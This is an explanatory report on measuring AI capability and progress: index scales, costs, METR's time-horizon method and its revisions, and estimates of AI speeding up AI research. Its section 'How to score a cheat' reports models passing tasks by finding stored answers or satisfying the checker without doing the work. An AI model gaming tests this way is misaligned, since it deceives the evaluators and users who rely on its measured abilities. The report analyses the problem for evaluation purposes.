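$$P = \frac{T^a}{T^a + B^a}$$

If $\theta$ rises by the same amount each year, $T$ multiplies by the same factor each year, so frontier progress is linear on one scale and exponential on the other. Because both scales predict exactly the same scores, no benchmark result can show which is right.

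Changing the scale can also remove the acceleration. If the ECI stays as it is up to about 133 and each point above that counts as 0.43 of a point, the frontier rises by about 6 points a year throughout. The curve for each benchmark then has to bend at 133 to match, but the predictions remain the same.

That scale is contrived, with its kink placed exactly where it hides the result. The logistic scale at least applies one simple rule to every benchmark, and the analysts didn't choose it to produce an acceleration. METR's time horizon, which has different units, also sped up, by 40% around October 2024. The two speed-ups differ by more than half, which weakens the support for a change of pace in 2024. The evidence that progress sped up is still stronger than the evidence that its speed nearly doubled.

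Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Models* applies measurement theorists' test for equal steps to AI. Suppose Model B does as well on a hard item as Model A does on an easy one, and Model C does as well on the hard item as B does on the easy one. The steps from A to B and from B to C each make up for the same increase in difficulty, so they count as equal. The scale has equal steps only if every other pair of items gives the same result. Testers can check this with AI because they can run a model on one item many times and observe its success rate. The ECI would fail the test in general because its benchmarks differ in discrimination, so steps that are equal on one pair of benchmarks would be unequal on another.

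The number of months one company lags behind another depends only on the order of the models' scores and their release dates. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change it, although refitting the index might. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored 157.3. OpenAI had passed that level in early March with GPT-5.4 Pro, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind the frontier. Forecasts that extend the ECI trend need each point to represent the same gain in capability across the scale, or at least a trend that stays straight on the chosen scale.

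### A weighted average instead of a fitted scale

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses a simpler method. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores, and the set of tests changes between versions. Suppose a model scores 90, 80 and 70 on three equally weighted tests, for an average of 80. If a new version of the index replaces the first test with a harder one on which the model scores 30, its average falls to 60. The model is no worse, so scores from different versions of the index cannot be compared on one chart.

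The average is easier to check than the ECI, since a reader can reproduce it from the scores and the weights. But five points on an easy test raise it as much as five on a hard one with the same weight, so it does not solve the problem of equal steps. It can also hide differences between models. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same overall score of 53 at maximum effort, but Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58 in medicine and health and Astra scored 52.

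### What the same performance costs

At low effort, Astra scored 46 at $0.82 per task, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 47 at $2.37. Running Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort added six points and raised its cost to over $7 per task. Buyers need both the score and the cost, as does anyone trying to tell how much of a new record comes from better technology and how much from heavier spending.

Higher spending per answer may explain some of the ECI's recent rise. Several of the records were set by OpenAI's Pro models, which use more computation per answer and cost more. GPT-5 Pro was only 0.3 points ahead of GPT-5, but GPT-5.5 Pro was 3 points ahead of GPT-5.5. The standard models improved by about 12 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, while the rate from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro was 16 to 17 points a year. Each score is uncertain by several points, so these rates are rough, but a chart of records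 combines gains from better models with gains from spending more per answer.

The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen quickly. Epoch AI used three years of results on six benchmarks to track the price per token of models that reached a given score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the performance levels, the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, though the fastest drops were recent, so they may not last.

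In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), mostly from MIT FutureTech, found that the price of running a benchmark at a given level of performance fell more slowly, by about 5-fold to 10-fold a year for frontier models. After two years, a 40-fold annual fall would leave a price at 1/1,600 of its starting level, while a 10-fold annual fall would leave it at 1/100.

The disagreement is probably due mainly to the number of tokens used per question. Suppose an older model costs $30 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens per question, which comes to 3 cents. A newer reasoning model reaches the same score at $1 per million tokens but uses 10,000 tokens per question, which comes to 1 cent. The price per token has fallen 30-fold, but the price per question has fallen only 3-fold. The choice of performance level also matters, since Epoch AI's slowest rate falls within the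 MIT range.

Both studies track prices, which companies can change for commercial reasons. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 at $2 per million input tokens and planned to raise the price to $3 in September, but in August it made the lower price permanent. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports more broadly that prices keep falling for cheap and mid-range models, while those of the most capable models hold steady or fall more slowly. A user who always wants the best model may therefore see little of the decline.

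Even the price per question leaves out failures and the cost of finding them. If each attempt costs $c$, a person spends $h$ checking it, and the model succeeds with probability $p$, the expected cost of one completed task is

$$\frac{c + h}{p}$$

provided that the attempts are independent and the user keeps trying until one works. Suppose that checking costs $5. A cheap model that charges $0.10 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $10.20 per completed task. A model that charges $1 and succeeds 90% of the time costs $6.67, although each attempt is ten times as expensive.

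## Measuring capability by the length of human tasks

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability in hours of skilled human work. This unit is more familiar than points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a ten-point rise doesn't show what a model can now do. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take skilled people two hours, and may itself need only a few minutes for each. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on coding agents and the software business, points out that the horizon is also not the time an agent can work unattended.

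### Timing people and running models

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe METR's method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people from one second to 30 hours. In a three-second task, the model must identify which of four file names is a shell script. In a nine-minute task, it must repair the input files of a molecular simulation. In one eight-hour task, it must speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30. A program grades every answer, so the suite contains only tasks whose results a program can check.

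The researchers then timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the human time is two hours. Excluding the very short tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

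Each model attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers recorded every run as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, they set the pass mark at roughly the human level.

### The 50% and 80% points

For each model, METR fits a curve to the results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula with the logarithm of human time in place of the item's difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, regard linking difficulty to an outside scale as the method's main idea.

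Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

$$t_{80} = h\,e^{-\ln 4/\beta}$$

On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The slope follows from the two figures:

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(289/27)} = \frac{1.39}{2.37} \approx 0.58$$

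With this slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. Opus 4.5 would succeed about 70% of the time on one-hour tasks, 50% on tasks just under five hours long, and 40% on tasks nearly ten hours long. Its 95% horizon would be under two minutes, though Kwa and colleagues warn that they have too little data to measure horizons at such high success rates.

That curve is unusually flat. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while Opus 4.5's is nearly eleven times shorter. The Decoder took this to mean that the model mainly stands out on longer tasks, but much of the flatness may be noise. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 26 models and found that giving every model the same slope predicted held-out results better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. If every model does have the same slope, the ratio between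 the two horizons is also the same, and the 27-minute estimate of Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is too low.

Some gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is still to be expected. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers the idea that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. The chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by $h$, so $p = 2^{-t/h}$ and the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon would be 93 minutes. One reason for a wider gap is that tasks of equal length are not equally hard for a model. Models always fail at some spatial puzzles that people solve in moments, but may easily complete other tasks that would take a person all day. Mixing such tasks flattens the curve of success rate against task length.

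### The trend and its revisions

METR estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in 2019 and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes in 2025, which is nearly 12 doublings in a little over six years. The fitted line gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. Requiring 80% success changed the horizons a lot, but the doubling time was almost the same, at 204 days.

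Kwa and colleagues also read samples of failed runs. In 12 of 31 runs, a GPT-4 model from late 2023 repeated an action that had already failed, while o1 did so in 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. It also replaced its own testing software with Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute. On the old tasks, the switch to Inspect lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9 minutes to 6 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164, though the uncertainty intervals overlap heavily.

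| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min | 32–106 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 min | 74–201 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 min | 117–480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 min | 170–729 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

The Opus 4.6 row comes from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the others from METR's January table.

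The revision changed the trend as well as the individual values. The estimate for the first GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214. The doubling time calculated from those two models alone fell from about 6.2 months to 4.9, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

| Models released | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
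|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with original results for the oldest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its modelling, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% drop is about a third of a doubling, or roughly a month of progress at the recent pace. The error mattered for comparing two rival models but barely affected the trend over several years.

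*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a larger revision on 20 November, with a new task suite called TH2. Some of the new tasks should take people far longer than anything in the original suite, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. The doubling time is now about 3.6 months, or 110 days. This is within January's interval for models since 2023 and longer than the 89 days for models since 2024. The new estimate therefore supports continued fast growth, but it is poor evidence that the pace changed during 2026, because two suites with different tasks can easily give doubling times 20 days apart.

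### Few long tasks

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the model usually solves and some that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so little remained to put an upper limit on its ability, which is why its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and Lee points out that nobody could tell whether the jump was real or a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

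A flat slope makes the problem worse. If chance raises a model's success rate around its 50% point by five percentage points, the estimated horizon rises by about 40% with Opus 4.5's slope of 0.58, but by only 22% with a slope of 1. The original suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so one extra success on them raised the success rate for that group by seven percentage points.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the January suite as nearly saturated. METR responded by excluding models from the trend fit when their estimated 50% horizon exceeds 16 hours. The rule is sensible because those estimates are unreliable, but it pulls the recent end of the trend line down a little. A model with a true horizon of 14 hours stays in the fit if bad luck lowers its estimate to 10 hours but drops out if good luck raises it to 20. The rule also excludes the strongest models of 2026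 from the trend on that suite.

### Uncertain human times

METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the January suite, compared with 6 of 14 in the original, so the revision relied more heavily on estimates of how long these tasks take. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of all tasks in the January suite have times estimated by an expert, because METR could not get human timings or judged them invalid.

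How much this matters depends on the shape of the error. If every human time is too short by the same factor $k$, every true horizon is $k$ times longer, and

$$\ln(kh) = \ln k + \ln h$$

If every task really takes $k$ times its estimated length, the line of log time horizon against date moves up by $\ln k$. Its slope stays the same, so the doubling time doesn't change. Errors that grow with task length change the slope, but only large ones change it much. Suppose a task estimated at $t$ minutes really takes $t^{1.1}$ minutes. An eight-hour task would then take nearly 15 hours, but the doubling time would fall by only 9%, from 131 days to 119.

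ErnestScribbler (2026), in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran the analysis and reached a similar conclusion. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a consistent error as large as the typical spread between testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who gave up after, for example, six hours, and so makes a task look shorter than it is for a typical tester. Accounting for them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

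The post describes one possible bias that the public data cannot rule out. If METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger testers, the human times for long tasks are too short, so the recent horizons are too low and the true trend is steeper than the measured one. Kwa and colleagues saw a related effect when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, where horizons doubled in about 70 days, against 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the human times for SWE-bench's easiest tasks were too short. Annotators had estimated SWE-bench's times for engineers familiar with the code.

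In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects to the benchmark's tasks and argues that METR timed too few people and drew them from its own circle. Witkin concludes that the benchmark gives almost no information about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. The complaint about the people timed weakens a claim like "this model has a four-hour horizon" more than it weakens the trend, because a sample of unusually fast people shifts all the horizons together.

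Even with accurate timing, equal steps on the scale would not be equally difficult for AI. Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty for AI vary freely with human time instead of assuming a straight line, and found that it was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Frontier models crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 at the end of 2024, so some of the growth in those years was probably easier than it looks on the chart. That makes the equally fast growth since then more impressive. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the growth is exponential.

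### How to score a cheat

A model can pass a task without doing the work, for example by finding the stored answer or by writing a program that only satisfies the checker. METR has to decide how to count such runs. For example, a model might succeed legitimately in four of ten runs, cheat in three and fail in three. Its success rate would be 40% if cheats count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 57% if METR drops them. If cheating had a similar effect at every task length, and success fell with length at the rate it does for Opus 4.5, the time horizon would be more than eight times longer with cheats counted as successes than with cheats counted as failures.

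METR got three different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, depending on how it scored cheating. All three scoring rules have problems. Counting a cheat as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, when it may well have been able to. Dropping the run assumes that the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks, but it presumably cheats most on the ones it finds hard. Testers could instead close the loophole and rerun the task, but only if they have found the loophole.

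### Tasks that need judgement

A deeper objection is that automatically marked software tasks are the ones AI companies find easiest to train for. Epoch AI noted this about its own evidence of faster progress, which came mainly from programming and mathematics. Kwa and colleagues note that their tasks also differ from real work because they rarely involve other people or agents, scarce resources or mistakes with serious consequences. When they rated the longer tasks for "messiness", they found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length but improved on them at a similar rate. This is some reassurance about the trend, although even the messiest tasks were marked automatically.

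The November update includes tasks without one, chosen because they bear on automating AI research. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The models had improved at designing evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Yet no design was found useful. Perhaps a design can clear the bar without being worth a researcher's time to build. If so, the bar is too low to show when AI could take over this part of research.

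Success on these tasks depends on people's opinions, so METR can't simply put them on the time-horizon curve. Two researchers may disagree about whether a design is useful, and the same researchers may become harder to impress as models improve. METR's staff also judge work in their own speciality, where they know which ideas others have already tried. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and long-standing critic of AI hype, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the models' results.

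METR can describe the growth in AI capability on checkable tasks, such as coding, with one number. By contrast, the evidence on designing an experiment that a colleague would want to run is a change from one verbal grade to another over a year.

### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam bases his case against METR's curve on records of real research work inside AI companies. He puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's own figure to allow for vague or impossible assignments and faulty tools. METR-style estimates for the same companies' models are 41 and 33 times longer, or about six and nine hours.

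Naam estimates those longer horizons, which METR didn't measure, from a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The index has recently risen by about 14 points a year, which implies a doubling every 4.3 months, close to METR's own trend. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's. These ratios are probably too small, because the companies were using newer models by the autumn.

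OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's November report, presents the same work more favourably. It estimates how often agents complete research tasks on their own, grouped by how many hours the work would take a person. Both horizons can be worked out roughly from two of its groups by assuming that METR's formula holds and that tasks in each group take the geometric midpoint, 170 and 339 minutes:

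| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 133 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

At 50% success, the horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not far behind METR's trend. At 80% success, it barely grew. The agents got much better at long tasks they used to fail but hardly more dependable on short ones, so optimists and sceptics can both cite OpenAI's data accurately.

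The values in the 80% row are fragile because they come from extending a line through two points to task lengths far shorter than either. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 34% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 20 minutes, and at 36% it would be 13. The agreement with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he used more detailed data and an adjustment.

METR and OpenAI also measure hours differently. METR timed skilled people who were new to each task. OpenAI estimates how long people would take on tasks from its own research, and if it means its own researchers, they already know the code. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of this familiarity on a small set of METR's own software changes. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. AI did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from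 the staff's times. Dividing Naam's factor of 33 by 5 to 18 leaves a roughly two- to sevenfold gap.

Naam puts this correction at no more than tenfold and argues that the gap is much larger. A tenfold correction would reduce the gaps in his headline comparison from 33 times to about three at OpenAI, and from 41 times to about four at Google. Those are still large differences for anyone planning around the curve, but they amount to only about two doublings, or eight months of progress if the trend continues. His criticism of the forecasts that extend METR's curve depends more on growth than on the size of the gap.

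Growth is harder to compare, because a company's tasks change over time while METR's stay the same between suites. As agents improve, researchers are likely to give them vaguer and harder work, so success on "two-hour tasks" can stall even as the agents get better. The mix of work matters just as much. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded in 79% of tasks to monitor training runs, 35% of tasks to launch them and 25% of tasks to write code for running finished models. If assignments were split evenly between monitoring and writing code for running finished models, the average success rate would be 52%. If monitoring fell to a quarter of the assignments, the average would fall to 38.5%, even if the agents hadn't changed.

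Selection could also inflate an agent's success rate relative to what it would be on all of researchers' work, because they may skip tasks they expect the agent to botch. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show growth. Anthropic is largely absent from the comparison, partly because it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

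OpenAI reported that its models do less well on employees' assignments than on METR's original tasks, and Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret the difference. OpenAI could settle some of that disagreement by timing both its own researchers and outside engineers on a fixed sample of its internal tasks, then running each new model on the same sample.

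## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

OpenAI's researchers use agents to build the next generation of agents. If better models speed up the research that produces their successors, progress could accelerate, and forecasts that extend today's trends would underestimate it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, though those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

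People often confuse the share of research work that AI does, the speed-up of one researcher, and the speed-up of a company or a whole field. Suppose that AI writes all of a researcher's code, ten times as fast as she could. If coding used to take half of her working time, her work now takes $0.5 + 0.5/10$, or 55%, as long as before, so she works 1.8 times as fast. But if her project spends half its duration waiting for training runs, the project takes $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.55$, or 77.5%, as long as before, a speed-up of 1.3. The speed-up of the field would be smaller still if other companies lacked the tool.

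### Shares of the work

Companies can easily measure how much of their code AI writes. Alphabet reported in 2026 that AI generates half of the new code at Google. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. These figures don't show how long people would have taken to write the same code, or whether they would have written it at all.

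Anthropic described its R&D Automation Index in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. The index sorts research and development (R&D) work, not just coding, by level of automation. At level AL4, Claude leads the work and people supervise. The share of Anthropic's AI research at this level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. A model may be too generous about what counts as leading, and a change of rater could move the index even if the work stayed the same. Anthropic could test this by having people rate a sample of the work without seeing the model's ratings. The index also depends heavily on how "leading" is defined. In an August 2025 survey, Anthropic's engineers said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks to Claude, mostly tedious ones (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*).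 That is far above the index's figure for six months later, presumably because delegating a tedious task is different from letting Claude lead a piece of research.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. OpenAI made the measurements itself. In October, its agents still failed most four-to-eight-hour tasks when they worked alone, so the claim depends heavily on the condition that humans direct the work.

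To get from code to speed, an analyst has to make assumptions about the rest of a researcher's work. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, in a note that METR (2026) published in July, asked what this implies about one researcher's output. He assumed that coding originally took half of a researcher's time. The answer then depends on how easily extra code can replace other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If AI makes coding $g$ times as fast and researchers divide their time in the best way, code output grows by a factor $M$ and a researcher's total output by a factor $U$:

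$$M = \frac{2g^{\sigma}}{g^{\sigma-1}+1}, \qquad U = \left(\frac{g^{\sigma-1}+1}{2}\right)^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

Setting $M$ to 8 gives these values, which match the examples in Kwa's note:

| How well code replaces other work | Coding speed-up needed | Researcher's total speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly ($\sigma = 0.5$) | 23 times | 2.7 times |
| Moderately ($\sigma = 1$) | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| Very well ($\sigma = 3$) | 4.2 times | 3.1 times |

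Nobody knows the value of $\sigma$, but the total barely depends on it. The other assumptions matter much more. If AI-written code is so wordy that the eightfold increase is worth only fourfold, the total in the middle row falls to 2 times. If coding originally took a quarter of the time, it falls to 1.7 times. Kwa presents the result as his own opinion, which others at METR dispute, and notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

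### Trials with developers

METR's 2025 trial measured speed directly. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. If the programmers had decided for themselves, they would have chosen AI for the tasks that suited it, and any difference in time might have come from the tasks rather than from AI.

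In a METR trial, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. In the LessWrong thread *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant gave an interval for AI's effect on their own speed that ran from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speed-up. A trial of this size can therefore estimate an average effect but gives little information about the effect on any one person.

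In a February 2026 follow-up, METR (2026) reported results from a later trial with some of the original developers and a group of new ones:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Later trial, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| Later trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

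Both later intervals include zero, but METR thinks that AI probably did speed these developers up, and that selection hid the true effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others. If the developer keeps the first five out of the trial because doing them without AI would be tedious, the trial finds no effect, although AI would have saved a quarter of the total time. This problem gets worse as the tools improve. METR is also cautious about developers' reports of very large speed-ups, because its first trial showed how unreliable such reports are.

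These trials also don't measure AI research itself. Open-source programmers in 2025 had access to public models and, unlike researchers at an AI company, did not have to wait for a share of the company's computers to train a model.

### Asking staff

A company that ran a randomized trial on its own researchers would have to take their agents away at random, and many would object. OpenAI instead asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If output were proportional to headcount, a team that was indifferent between losing its agents and losing 40% of its people would be $1/0.6$, or about 1.7, times as productive with agents. This calculation takes the answers at face value, which is generous because nobody had to make the trade.

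METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. *Featured Research* reports that their median estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. When the question was worded the same way for each date, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027 (METR, 2026). The March 2025 estimate is hard to reconcile with the trial from that period, in which developers got slower with AI, though the survey covered different people and asked about value instead of time. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, which METR suspects is because they remembered the trial.

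Anthropic relied on a staff survey to assess the danger from automated research in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. In its updated review, METR did not object to the presentation, presumably because Anthropic had fixed the mistake.

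By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting far larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up employees does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. Even if the 12 were accurate, the overall gain would be much smaller. If it applied to steps that had taken half of a project's time, and the rest took as long as before, the project would go $1/(0.5 + 0.5/12)$, or about 1.8, times as fast.

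An outside estimate from the spring was much lower. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic a few months later.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic to find out whether the company's progress had sped up and how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR published its findings on 5 November.

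Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with sample tasks and the amounts agents had spent on them. METR also saw records of training compute (the computing power used to train models), algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. It interviewed about 15 key staff at Anthropic and met frequently with two of the company's specialists in measuring AI's effect on research. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

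METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. Their scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval reflects only uncertainty in the trend. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The team disagreed about how to read the evidence.

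Unreleased models affected the result. Anthropic finished training three, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the safety document published with that model, gave a speed-up of 1.7. According to Infobae, METR said its own estimate was higher because it included newer models.

METR also had to rule out the simplest explanation, that Anthropic had trained its models with more computing power. AI companies increase their training compute every year, so the earlier trend already includes that growth. To explain a faster trend, compute would have to grow at a faster *rate*. Suppose that compute growth accounted for half of Anthropic's progress before October 2025, and that everything else continued as before. For total progress to run 1.9 times as fast, the contribution of compute would have to rise by a factor $x$ such that

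$$0.5x + 0.5 = 1.9, \qquad x = 2.8$$

So the growth rate of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, would need to nearly triple. METR had the training records and was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the speed-up. Readers cannot check this because they cannot see the records. The finding also covers only training compute, so it does not show how much Anthropic gained from spending more on staff, data or experiments.

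### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, "perhaps ≈80%", but was very uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew later. Staff told METR that AI mainly helped people with their research and made few fully autonomous contributions.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, converted these figures into a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI. A simple way to get there is to treat the causes as multiplying each other. If the total speed-up is $S$ and AI accounts for a share $w$ of it on a logarithmic scale, then

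$$S_{\text{AI}} = S^{w}, \qquad 2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$$

The remaining causes contribute $2^{0.2}$, or about 1.15, and $1.74 \times 1.15 = 2$. If the causes add up instead, AI supplies 80% of the extra pace, and the answer is $1 + 0.8 \times (2 - 1) = 1.8$. The choice of method therefore matters little. The inputs matter more:

| Total speed-up | AI's share 50% | AI's share 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.1 | 1.2 |
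| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 3 times | 1.7 | 2.4 |

METR would find none of these totals surprising, so the evidence is compatible with AI either adding 10% to Anthropic's pace or more than doubling it.

Lifland and colleagues stress that making progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If half of progress still comes from compute growth that AI does not affect, research must produce improvements 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. Extra research effort also tends to have diminishing returns. If doubling effort yields only 1.4 times as many improvements, employees would have to be nearly six times as productive to reach that rate. On those assumptions, the Slack poll results look more plausible, though they are still poor evidence.

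### Objections to the November findings

A speed-up is a ratio, so a low starting rate inflates it. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, and METR itself lists an unusually slow start in 2023–2025 as a reason it may have overstated the change. If Anthropic's normal rate were a third higher than the starting rate, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 to 1.4.

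Public scores give some support to this objection. On Epoch AI's index, the best score from any company was still rising at about its post-2024 pace in June 2026, so progress at the public frontier had not doubled in speed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts that the released models alone could fit a steady trend with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. The two indices also contain different tests. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index has more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's scores at the top end. Both indices could be right if Anthropic sped up mainly on the tasks that its own index emphasises.

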